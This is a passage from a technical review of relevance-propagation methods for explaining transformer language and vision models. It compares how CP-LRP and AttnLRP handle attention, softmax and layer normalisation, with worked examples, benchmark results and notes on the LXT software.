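Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the language model LLaMa 2-7b. They gave it a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest, asked what height climbers reached in 1922, and used relevance propagation to explain the digit 3 in its answer. With either of the early softmax rules, relevances ranged from about −10^15 to 10^15 and the heatmap looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, or with CP-LRP, which sends no relevance through softmax, relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

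This diagnosis comes from the developers of a competing method, who demonstrated it on a single prompt. They changed only the softmax rule and kept AttnLRP's rules everywhere else, so they did not run the earlier methods as published. This difference matters most for the 2020 translation study, whose positive-only rule would divide by the positive term, 3, instead of the sum, 0, and the relevance would stay at 0.3. The arithmetic is still easy to verify, and it applies wherever one of these softmax rules sits directly above the epsilon rule.

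## Holding attention weights and normalisation factors constant

Ali and colleagues developed CP-LRP (conservative propagation) after finding that Gradient×Input does not conserve relevance in attention heads and layer normalisation. CP-LRP fixes both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants. It also avoids the explosion because it sends no relevance through the softmax.

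### Why Gradient×Input miscounts

The sum of the Gradient×Input scores for a layer's inputs is the rate at which the network's output changes when all those inputs grow by the same small percentage. A weighted sum without a bias grows by the same percentage as its inputs, so the scores have the same total at the layer's inputs and outputs.

Layer normalisation behaves differently because it divides by the standard deviation of its own inputs. If every coordinate of a token's vector grows by 1%, the divisor also grows by 1%, and the result hardly changes. To find out how much of the response is left, multiply every coordinate by a number t:

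```
y_j(t) = t · (x_j − mean) / √(t² · Var + δ)
```

The slope of this function at t = 1 is y_j · (1 − Var/(Var + δ)). Each output therefore responds with only that fraction of its value, and the relevances follow the same equation:

```
Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var/(Var + δ)) · Σ_j R(y_j)
```

Ali and colleagues reach this result by working out the individual derivatives. If the variance is 1 and δ is one millionth, values that Achtibat and colleagues describe as common, only a millionth of the relevance remains. Many language models also normalise just before the output layer, so almost all the relevance disappears at the start of the backward pass.

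Only the sum of the scores goes to zero, not the individual scores. For example, normalising the vector (3, 0, −3) gives a first coordinate of about 1.22. If that coordinate is the network's output, Gradient×Input gives the three input coordinates scores of 0.20, 0 and −0.20. These scores can still be useful for ranking, but they do not add up to the output of 1.22.

In an attention head, the total can go wrong in either direction. When all the tokens grow by 1%, the head's output grows for two reasons. The vectors that the head copies are larger, which accounts for the relevance that arrived. The attention scores also change, because each score multiplies a query by a key and both have grown. Larger differences between the scores make the attention weights more uneven. Ali and colleagues express the resulting error as a covariance:

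```
Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x'_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 · Σ_j Cov_j(s, x) · ∂f/∂y_j
```

Here x_i are the tokens that the head attends to, x'_j are the tokens that supply the queries, and s are the attention scores. Cov_j is the covariance between scores and tokens, with the attention weights of query j as probabilities. The factor of 2 appears because the scores depend once on the keys and once on the queries. The equation omits the value matrix because the paper treats it as a separate linear layer. The paper states the equation for scores and tokens that average to zero, but both general terms in its appendix equal the covariance, so the equation holds without that assumption.

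The covariance is rarely zero, since the scores are computed from the tokens. For example, suppose a head attends to two tokens, the numbers 1 and 0, and uses them as both keys and values. A query of 2.2 gives scores of 2.2 and 0 and softmax weights of about 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 0.9. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.2, or about 0.2. Gradient×Input therefore distributes 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3, with 1.1 going to the first token and 0.2 to the query. In another head the covariance could be negative, and Gradient×Input would then distribute too little relevance.

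### Two layers made linear

CP-LRP computes the prediction as usual and then freezes two sets of numbers for the backward pass. With the attention weights p_ij fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum of the tokens, and the epsilon rule with ε = 0 applies to each coordinate:

```
R(x_i) = Σ_j  p_ij · x_i / (Σ_m p_mj · x_m) · R(y_j)
```

The queries no longer appear in the formula, so the tokens that supplied them get no relevance from this head. In the example, the first token gets 0.9, and the second token and the query get 0.

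With the divisor fixed, layer normalisation subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant. Both steps are linear, and the constant cancels when the epsilon rule divides each term by the sum of the terms. The table uses the earlier vector (3, 0, −3), whose output was 1.22, and adds the leave-one-out scores.

| Coordinate | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
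| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| Total | 0 | 1.22 | 0.33 |

CP-LRP restores the total, but it gives the last coordinate the wrong sign by the leave-one-out standard. The −3 lowers the mean, which raises the first coordinate's output, but it also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks every coordinate's output. The second effect is stronger, so setting the −3 to zero would raise the output from 1.22 to 1.41. CP-LRP counts only the first effect because it holds the standard deviation constant. The image networks with local renormalisation involved the same choice of whether to hold the normalisation factor constant, and the Taylor treatment did assign relevance to neurons that suppressed their neighbours.

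This sign error is in a single coordinate. A word's relevance is a sum over hundreds of coordinates, so such errors may partly cancel, but none of the tests below measures how much.

Achtibat and colleagues treat normalisation the same way in AttnLRP and justify this with a deep Taylor decomposition. They expand the division step around a vector of zeros, which gives the identity rule. The result again depends on the reference point, since expanding around the actual input gives Gradient×Input, whose total vanishes. Zero is also a poor reference point because the slope there is 1/√δ, which with the usual settings makes the first-order term about 1,000 times the real output. The derivation recovers the identity rule by either dropping the error term or assigning it back to the only input. It therefore shows that the rule fits the framework, but it is weak evidence that the divisor is irrelevant.

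### Detaching terms from the gradient

CP-LRP needs no special code for propagating relevance. As with the gates of an LSTM, detaching is enough. Ali and colleagues detach two terms, in brackets here, and then run ordinary Gradient×Input:

```
y_j = Σ_i [p_ij] · x_i                       in every attention head
y_i = (x_i − mean) / [√(Var + δ)]            in every normalisation layer
```

The prediction stays the same because the brackets change no values. Arras and colleagues prove that the gradients of the modified network, multiplied by the activations, are exactly the relevances given by the explicit rules. They also note that detaching makes the epsilon rule's stabiliser unnecessary. The relevance of y_j is y_j times a gradient, so the y_j in the denominator cancels and the software never divides by it.

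The same method works for activation functions. Writing g(z) as z · [g(z)/z] and detaching the ratio gives the identity rule. Ali and colleagues instead used ordinary gradients everywhere outside the attention heads and normalisation layers. According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementation with LRP rules for a complete transformer, including its feed-forward blocks, followed in 2023.

Detaching also saves time because the software computes fewer derivatives. On short film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient×Input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

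A practical danger of this approach is that if the programmer overlooks a normalisation layer, the total relevance passing through it drops to zero without an error. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, ran into this problem while extending LRP to vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. A widely used model library defines its own variants of the normalisation layer, so modifying the standard layer leaves them unchanged. The resulting maps still looked reasonable and did well in tests of whether the highest score falls on the object. Their code therefore stops if it finds an unmodified normalisation layer, and records the total relevance at each stage of the network.

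### Which of the two changes helps

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on a transformer for film reviews and on a graph transformer that recognises handwritten digits from small image patches. They plotted the sum of the input relevances against the network's output for many examples. With CP-LRP, the points lay near the diagonal. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to biases, but their use of ordinary gradients at curved activation functions could also contribute. With Gradient×Input on the digits, the sum tended to fall as the output rose.

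They then ran two perturbation tests on nine datasets, including reviews, tweets, dialogue, digits and molecules. The activation test starts with every word replaced by a placeholder and restores the words in order of relevance, highest first. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The pruning test starts with the full input and removes the parts with the smallest absolute relevance first. It measures the squared change in the network's output scores, so lower is better.

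The table shows results for short film reviews (SST-2) and for molecules that may block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. Attention times gradient is the 2021 method from Chefer's team, which no longer used LRP.

| Method | Reviews, activation | Reviews, pruning | Molecules, activation | Molecules, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.624 | 1.95 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.653 | 1.77 |
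| Attention times gradient | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.675 | 1.66 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.646 | 2.06 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.645 | 2.08 |
| Constant divisor only | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.702 | 1.65 |
| CP-LRP (both) | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.707 | 1.61 |

CP-LRP had the best result on all nine datasets in both tests. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule, which holds the divisor constant. In the activation test, this rule alone raised the score by 0.005 to 0.083 over Gradient×Input, and holding the attention weights constant as well added another 0.001 to 0.015. Without the normalisation rule, constant attention weights sometimes made the results worse, for example lowering the activation score from 0.920 to 0.911 on the longer film reviews of the IMDB collection.

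These experiments are therefore strong evidence for fixing the divisor but only modest evidence for fixing the attention weights. All the variants either hold the attention weights constant or use ordinary gradients through them, so the experiments do not test whether another rule for sending relevance to queries and keys would work better than both.

The digit results also show that a method can rank patches well without conserving relevance. Gradient×Input failed the conservation check badly on this task but scored 0.942 in the activation test, against 0.948 for CP-LRP. It would have worked almost as well as CP-LRP for identifying which patches matter most. Conservation matters when relevance is interpreted as a share of the score, for example to claim that one patch supplied a third of it.

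Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, after others had trained it on film reviews. They explained the difference between its positive and negative scores and compared the relevance of names. Male and female names had similar distributions overall. The names with the strongest positive relevance were mostly common Western male ones such as "lee" and "barry", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those with the strongest negative relevance. The advantage over template sentences is that the reviews are real. But the researchers did not swap names within a review to check whether the prediction changed, so the ranking is best treated as a list of possible biases to test.

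### The same rule as in LSTMs

An attention head multiplies a weight between 0 and 1 by a value, just as an LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal. CP-LRP gives all the relevance to the value and none to the weight, which is the signal-take-all rule. Ali and colleagues cite the work on LSTMs as a precedent, and Arras and colleagues confirm that the two rules are equivalent.

As in an LSTM, the weight still affects how much relevance the value gets, but the rule passes no relevance back through the weight to the tokens that determined it. This may matter more in a transformer. An LSTM's gate and signal are both computed from the current input and the previous output, so a word that opens a gate can still receive relevance through the signal. In an attention head, one token can set the weights while other tokens supply everything the head copies, in which case the token that set the weights gets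 no relevance through that head.

ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), makes the same simplification, although it grew out of a different line of work. It relies on the skip connections, through which every block adds its output to a running total. A token's final vector is therefore the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks. The score for a possible next word is a linear function of that vector, so it splits into one contribution per block.

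The contribution of an attention block then splits into one part for each token it attends to. This second split requires holding the attention weights and the normalisation divisor constant. A token's vector in an upper layer already mixes several input words, so the method also estimates how much of each vector comes from each word. Like attention rollout, it multiplies these estimates across layers, but it bases them on the vectors that the tokens contribute as well as on the attention weights.

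Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the last step with the word "upon" and the prediction "time". Two vectors in an upper layer add 10 and 4 to the score for "time". If "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution to the score is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6.

ALTI-Logit differs from CP-LRP at the feed-forward blocks. CP-LRP sends relevance back through them to the words. ALTI-Logit stops there and lists each block's contribution as a separate item:

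```
score = Σ (contributions of input words) + Σ (contributions of feed-forward blocks)
```

The sum is complete, apart from biases, but the second part is not traced to any word. This can hide a clear dependence on the input. Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward neuron in the language model GPT-2 that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that". In a sentence beginning "William described this", it raises the score of "movie" relative to "movies". The neuron responds to the determiner, but ALTI-Logit attributes its effect to the feed-forward block and none of it to "this".

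ALTI-Logit nevertheless did well in tests of grammar such as subject-verb agreement. It ranked the decisive words higher than gradients and word removal did, especially when the subject was far from the verb. Arras and colleagues later found that some sentences were labelled wrongly, because the answer key marked the first subject even when the verb belonged to another one. With correct labels, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on the smallest GPT-2 model, compared with about 0.60 in the original paper. A score of 1 means that the subject always ranks first. CP-LRP scored 0.71 on the same model, but on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 it scored 0.62 and ALTI-Logit 0.56.

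Holding attention weights constant also worked well for matching words in translation. Ferrando and colleagues measured how much each German word added to the score of an English word, and compared the results with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. In the best layer, the alignment error was 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for the attention weights alone. The method suits this task because the aim is to find which source word supplied the content.

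### What the query word loses

In the small attention head, the values were 1 and 0, the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, and the output was 0.9. If a different query word changes the query from 2.2 to −2.2, the scores become −2.2 and 0, the weights reverse, and the output falls to 0.1. Changing the query word changes the output by 0.8, but for the original input, CP-LRP assigns the query word zero relevance through this head and gives the full 0.9 to the first token.

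CP-LRP also misses an effect of the second token. This token gets no relevance because its value is 0, but it receives a tenth of the attention, which would otherwise go to the first token. If the head could not attend to the second token, the output would rise from 0.9 to 1.

The query word may still receive relevance through the skip connection, which carries its own vector forward, or through other heads that copy from it. That relevance reflects the content the word adds to later layers, not its effect on where this head attends. If a question at the end of a document determines which passage a head copies, the relevance through that head goes to the passage rather than the question. Signal-take-all made the same mistake in the LSTM moneybag experiment, where it gave relevance to the coins but none to the bag, without which the coins did not count.

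Ordinary gradients are not a good remedy. Gradient×Input gives the query 0.2 in this example, and the query's share shrinks as the attention weights get closer to 0 and 1. If the weights were 0.999 and 0.001, the query would get about 0.007, although swapping them would change the output by almost 1. A softmax this close to its limit barely responds to small changes in the query, even when a very different query would change the output a lot.

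Achtibat and colleagues add the practical objection that CP-LRP cannot identify the neurons that make a head attend to one token over another, because no relevance reaches the query and key vectors. Their method, AttnLRP, propagates relevance to these vectors.

### The case for stopping at the values

CP-LRP is numerically stable and also keeps the total relevance close to the output score, which is why Nishankar and colleagues chose it as their default. In their experiments, the explanation retained 0.82 of the output score with attention weights held constant, but only 0.29 with AttnLRP's softmax rule. Biases and stabilisers are a likely reason the first figure is below 1. They chose CP-LRP even though the softmax rule was better at locating the object on a standard vision transformer.

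Other methods make similar choices. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), a newer method, DAVE, also fixes the attention weights and normalisation statistics and uses only the value path. *RelP* (2025) also adopts constant attention weights and normalisation divisors to trace components inside language models. *LibraGrad* (2024) prunes and rescales paths in the backward pass of vision transformers so that gradient-based scores add up to the output again. Even Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, since they found little difference in accuracy there.

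Holding attention weights constant can also make relevance scores agree better with the effect of removing words. You and colleagues compared relevances with leave-one-out scores on BERT. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, which holds the weights constant, and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which does not. When they switched from one method to the other layer by layer, constant attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. These are too low for either method to reliably predict the effect of removing a single word.

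## Passing relevance through softmax to queries and keys

Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP sends half of a head's relevance through the attention weights and the softmax to the queries and keys. Early softmax rules made relevance explode at this step. Achtibat and colleagues found a rule that stays stable but loses much of the relevance on the way.

### From the output back to the query

AttnLRP propagates relevance backward through an attention head in three steps. The formulas use c for one coordinate of a vector and omit the epsilon rule's stabiliser.

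```
1. From the output to the weights and values
   R(p_ij) = ½ · Σ_c (p_ij · v_ic / y_jc) · R(y_jc)
   R(v_ic) = ½ · Σ_j (p_ij · v_ic / y_jc) · R(y_jc)

2. From the weights to the scores
   R(s_ij) = s_ij · ( R(p_ij) − p_ij · Σ_m R(p_mj) )

3. From the scores to the queries and keys
   R(q_jc) = ½ · Σ_i (q_jc · k_ic / (√d · s_ij)) · R(s_ij)
   R(k_ic) = ½ · Σ_j (q_jc · k_ic / (√d · s_ij)) · R(s_ij)
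```

Steps 1 and 3 are matrix products, for which AttnLRP combines the epsilon rule with the equal split. Step 2 applies the softmax rule. The layers that compute queries, keys and values from the tokens are weighted sums, so the epsilon rule propagates relevance through them back to the tokens.

In the small example head from the discussion of CP-LRP, the two tokens have values of 1 and 0, scores of 2.197 and 0, and softmax weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output and the relevance to be distributed are both 0.9.

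1. The second token's value is 0, so the whole output comes from the first token. Its value gets 0.45 and its weight gets 0.45.
2. The first score gets 2.197 × (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.45), or about 0.10. The second score is 0 and gets nothing.
3. The 0.10 splits into about 0.05 for the query and 0.05 for the first token's key.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient×Input | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
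| First token | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Second token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Lost in the softmax | 0 | 0.35 | – | – |

The head is invented, so these numbers are not evidence of how much relevance a trained model loses. In this example, AttnLRP assigns the query only an eighth of its leave-one-out score, and CP-LRP assigns it nothing. The AttnLRP value is exactly a quarter of the Gradient×Input value, because AttnLRP halves the relevance at both products and otherwise follows the ordinary gradient.

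### Where the softmax rule comes from

Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule from a first-order expansion of the softmax around the actual scores. Take a single query and drop its index. If score i rises slightly, its own weight rises at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and every other weight p_j falls at the rate p_i·p_j. Each weight is then a sum of one term per score and a remainder b_j:

```
p_j = Σ_i (∂p_j/∂s_i) · s_i + b_j
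```

The epsilon rule pays each term in proportion to its size. Dividing the terms by p_j gives the messages from weight j:

```
to its own score:        s_j · (1 − p_j) · R(p_j)
to another score i:      −p_i · s_i · R(p_j)
```

Adding up all the relevance that score i receives gives the rule in step 2. The remainder b_j acts like the bias in a weighted sum and keeps its share of the relevance. In the example, the first weight, 0.9, is the sum of a term of about 0.20 from its score and a remainder of 0.70. The remainder therefore absorbs 78% of the weight's relevance, which is the 0.35 missing from the table.

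Earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax needs a bias term because its output is not zero when its inputs are. If all N scores are zero, every weight is still 1/N, which cannot be attributed to any score. Their rule for products has no bias term because a product of zeros is zero.

The bias term also solves the stability problem. Every message contains the score as a factor, so a score of zero gets no relevance, and the next step never divides a positive amount of relevance by zero. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) adopt the same expansion for this reason in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They call it stable but non-conservative, and accept that their relevance scores no longer add up to the output.

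The 1/N argument justifies much less absorption than occurs. With two tokens, scores of zero give weights of 0.5, but the remainder in the example is 0.70. The gap is far larger in a long text. If one of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.999 and the others all have scores of zero, the remainder for that token is about 0.985, while the softmax of zeros would be only 0.001. Almost all of that remainder is the error from approximating a steep curve with a straight line, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is part of the bias term.

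The paper rejects the same kind of expansion for layer normalisation as not meaningful, because the remainder would absorb nearly all the relevance. This also happens in a softmax that puts almost all its weight on one token, but the paper accepts the expansion there, arguing that attention has a second route for relevance through the values, which still receive their half.

### A constant added to every score

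Adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the relevance of the scores changes, because the rule multiplies by each score's value. The table continues the invented example.

| Constant added | Scores | Weights | Relevance of the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.197 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 and 0 | 0.10 |
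| −2.197 | 0 and −2.197 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 12.197 and 10 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.55 and −0.45 | 0.10 |

The total stays the same because the amounts added and subtracted cancel. The query receives half of that total, so the constant does not affect the query's relevance.

Whether the constant changes the tokens' relevance depends on where it comes from. If the layer that computes the keys has a bias, the dot product of that bias with the query adds the same amount to every score. The epsilon rule then assigns the extra relevance to the bias, and the tokens get the relevance they would have had without it. But the constant can also come from content that all the tokens share. If the keys are 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, the attention weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, but the first key's relevance doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 and the second key's falls from 0 to −0.05.

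### When the head is certain

Jantsch and colleagues use the slope of the softmax to express a score's effect on the head's output as its attention weight times the difference between its token's value and the weighted average of values that the head outputs. When one token has almost all the weight, every score has almost no effect. The average is nearly identical to that token's value, so the difference is close to zero, and the other tokens' weights are tiny.

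In the next table, the first score in the two-token head varies and the second stays at zero. The third column shows how much the output falls if the query is set to zero, which makes both weights 0.5.

| First score | First token's weight | Effect of removing the query | Query's relevance in AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.049 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.018 |
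| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

As with Gradient×Input, the most decisive query gets almost no credit. For such a head, AttnLRP behaves like CP-LRP with half the relevance discarded. Such losses probably explain part of why AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the output score in the result from Nishankar and colleagues.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss the vanishing slope mainly for a softmax at the end of a classifier, which has no value path beside it. If the classifier is nearly certain, the relevance can stop there. They suggest dividing the scores by a larger number, the temperature, to make the softmax less extreme. They did not test this because they always removed the final softmax and explained the raw score instead.

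A head can also lose its slope without being certain about a single token. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, prove that the gradient becomes small when all the strongly attended tokens carry similar values. They write it as

```
∂z/∂s_j = p_j · Σ_k p_k · (g_j − g_k)
```

where z is the model's output and g_k is its derivative with respect to attention weight k. Similar values make g_j and g_k nearly equal, so the differences disappear.

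For example, let three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.997. Setting one high score to zero lowers the output by only 0.003, because the softmax moves the weight to the other token, which has the same value. Setting both to zero lowers it by 0.33. AttnLRP gives each high score a relevance of about 0.004. Leave-one-out scores are also this small, so agreement with them is a poor test of a method in such cases. Edin and colleagues call this shift of weight attention self-repair and found it in all the language models they examined.

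One remedy raises the softmax temperature in the backward pass only, which leaves the prediction unchanged. It keeps AttnLRP's rules of halving relevance at products and treating the normalisation divisor as a constant. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents the method with a temperature of 2. In the two-token head with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, this raises the query's relevance from 0.0017 to about 0.026, which is fifteen times as much but still far below the effect of removing the query. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the change is negligible.

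Edin and colleagues found this remedy by trying modifications and keeping those that best matched the effect of removing several scores together. The temperature therefore has no derivation comparable to the softmax rule's. The full method, GIM, outperformed existing gradient-based methods on attribution tasks with seven language models.

Another solution is to recompute the softmax with a replacement query or key instead of using its slope. *AtP* (2024), a method for finding important components in language models, does this and then multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the two-token head, replacing the query with zero changes the first weight from 0.9 to 0.5, so the query gets 0.4, which equals its leave-one-out score within the head. But the scores depend on the chosen replacement, and they do not add up to a fixed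 total as relevances are supposed to.

### Two objections to the rule

You et al. raise two objections to propagating relevance through the softmax. One is structural bias. When all scores are equal, the softmax produces uniform attention, which is a default and not evidence from the input. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over inputs whose leave-one-out scores would be near zero.

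The objection applies more to the older rule, which shared the constant equally, than to AttnLRP. In AttnLRP, scores of zero receive no relevance, and the bias term absorbs the default attention. The objection still holds only in that relevance is lost to the default attention, because half of what reaches the head goes to the weights first.

The other objection, linearisation error, is harder to answer. You et al. consider scores that are large but similar, so the attention weights are nearly equal, yet removing one input would change them drastically. They argue that the slope of the softmax at the actual scores then reveals little about the effect of that removal.

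The linear approximation can exaggerate a score's influence in a flat softmax as well as understate it in a confident one. If two scores are both 10 and their values are 1 and 0, the output is 0.5. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by almost 0.5, and setting the second to zero raises it by almost as much. AttnLRP gives the two scores relevances of 1.25 and −1.25. If both scores were 20, the relevances would double to 2.5 and −2.5, although the attention weights and the effects of setting either score to zero would be practically the same.

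As evidence, You and colleagues offer the comparison on BERT in which CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out scores. But CP-LRP both drops the softmax rule and gives the values all the relevance instead of half, so either change could explain the better agreement. A fairer test would keep the halving and vary only the softmax rule.

### The original results

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models since replaced by newer ones. For the language model LLaMA 2-7b, they ran the deletion test in both orders and measured the area between the two curves of the model's raw output. The two tasks were predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles from 512 tokens of context and classifying film reviews.

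The question-answering test measured how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer in the passage, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. Mixtral 8x7b is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing layer chooses among several feed-forward networks for each token. Flan-T5-XL is an older design with a separate encoder and decoder. The table also includes attention times gradient, the 2021 method from Chefer's team.

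| Model and task | Attention times gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | 9.79 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | 1.61 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP was best or tied for best on all four tasks. Its large gain over CP-LRP on Mixtral needs careful interpretation, since the simpler attention method reached 0.91 on that model. CP-LRP did unusually badly there, mostly for reasons other than how it handles attention.

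In an ablation, Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP everywhere and replaced its rules in one type of layer after another. Changing the attention rules raised the Wikipedia score from 7.85 to 9.49, and then changing the rule for products in the feed-forward layers raised it to 10.93. On Mixtral, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with the feed-forward rule and to 0.96 with the rules for the routing layer. The attention rules thus account for about half of the improvement on Wikipedia and less than half on Mixtral. The improvement was small on Flan-T5, which has neither of the other two layer types.

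Even the part due to attention does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because switching the attention rules also introduces the equal split. The question-answering measure also does not test whether AttnLRP assigns relevance to the words that direct attention. Scores on this measure rise when relevance falls on the answer, which is the content the model copies, and relevance on the question counts as an error.

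In one of the paper's examples, Mixtral was asked which country Normandy is in and answered "France". AttnLRP highlighted "France" most strongly in the passage, while CP-LRP highlighted "Normandy". Under the measure, only AttnLRP was correct. But "France" is the right answer because the question is about Normandy, so a method that follows the query-key path might reasonably highlight "Normandy". Achtibat and colleagues concede that a model can rely on more than the marked answer, and they use the measure to identify a trend.

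They also used AttnLRP to compute the relevance of individual neurons in the language model Phi-1.5, which led them to a neuron that responds to texts about cold places. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with a candy store instead of the Arctic. These neurons are in the feed-forward layers, which CP-LRP can also reach, so the demonstration doesn't test the relevance that only AttnLRP assigns to the neurons of queries and keys.

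A later comparison, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), found a smaller difference between the methods, reporting that AttnLRP and CP-LRP perform comparably when used to diagnose why language models fail on realistic tasks.

### The gamma rule for vision transformers

On images, the rule for weighted sums mattered far more than the softmax rule. With the epsilon rule, CP-LRP produced noisy heatmaps on vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradients that fluctuate wildly in deep networks. They saw no such noise in language models and suspect that the discrete nature of text is part of the reason.

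Their solution is the gamma rule, an older LRP rule that gives extra weight to the terms that agree with the sign of the sum. For a positive sum it is

```
R_(i←j) = (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ · Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j
```

where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a negative sum, the rule boosts the negative terms instead. Setting γ to 0 gives the epsilon rule without its stabiliser, and a very large γ gives the positive-only rule.

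The effect is greatest when terms nearly cancel. With terms of 6 and −5.9, the epsilon rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 60 and −59. With γ = 0.25, the factors are about 4.7 and −3.7. With terms of 6 and −1, the epsilon rule's factors are already small, and γ changes them only from 1.2 and −0.2 to about 1.15 and −0.15. The factors still sum to 1, but the γ rule gives less weight to evidence against the output.

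Achtibat and colleagues tested three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, again measuring the area between the two deletion curves.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Switching to the gamma rule more than doubled CP-LRP's score on the first model. Also passing relevance through the attention weights added only 0.13. Comparing AttnLRP with the original CP-LRP would have made the improvement seem to come from attention, when almost all of it came from the rule used in another layer.

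The value of γ needs tuning. Achtibat and colleagues searched over combinations of rules for different layer types and kept the one that did best in the deletion test. It uses γ = 0.25 for the convolution that processes the image patches and γ = 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention, and keeps the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside attention. The best settings were the same for CP-LRP and AttnLRP, which makes the comparison between them fair, but they warn that other models may need different values.

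Few users will repeat a search that takes so much computation. In LXT's *Quickstart*, a tutorial for the software that accompanies AttnLRP, the code produces heatmaps for 15 combinations of γ values and the user judges them by eye. This is quick, but it favours settings that make the heatmap look convincing. If the network classified a photograph of a wolf by the snow in the background, a user might discard the accurate heatmap and keep one that highlights the wolf.

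### Software

The first version of LXT replaced the backward step of each operation with an explicit relevance formula. Arras and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary automatic differentiation can do the same job. Detaching already handles normalisation and activation functions, so only the two new rules were missing. For a product a·b, the program computes

```
½ · (a · b) + [½ · (a · b)]
```

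and detaches the part in brackets. The value is still a·b, but the derivatives are half as large, which gives the equal split.

The softmax needs no change, because substituting its derivatives into Gradient×Input gives exactly the rule in step 2. This equivalence simplifies the implementation, but it also means that AttnLRP's softmax rule has every weakness of the ordinary gradient.

Arras and colleagues released this version as LRPx and timed it against LXT on 1,000 sentences. LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, depending on the graphics processor. The technique has since become the recommended implementation in LXT, where the explicit formulas remain available as a slower alternative.

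An explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Memory is the tighter constraint, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer. Recomputing some of these results instead of storing them reduces memory use but requires a second forward pass. Even so, Achtibat and colleagues could not explain a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with its full context of 4,096 tokens on four 40-gigabyte processors. Methods that only remove inputs and rerun the model did fit in memory, though they need many more passes.

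LXT works better for some models than others. According to its package description, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, relevance in Qwen 3 models is skewed toward the first token. GPT-2's raw scores are mostly negative, which can reverse the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. The LXT tutorial recommends explaining the chosen word's score minus the average score over the vocabulary, or switching to CP-LRP.

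## Relevance that belongs to a token's position

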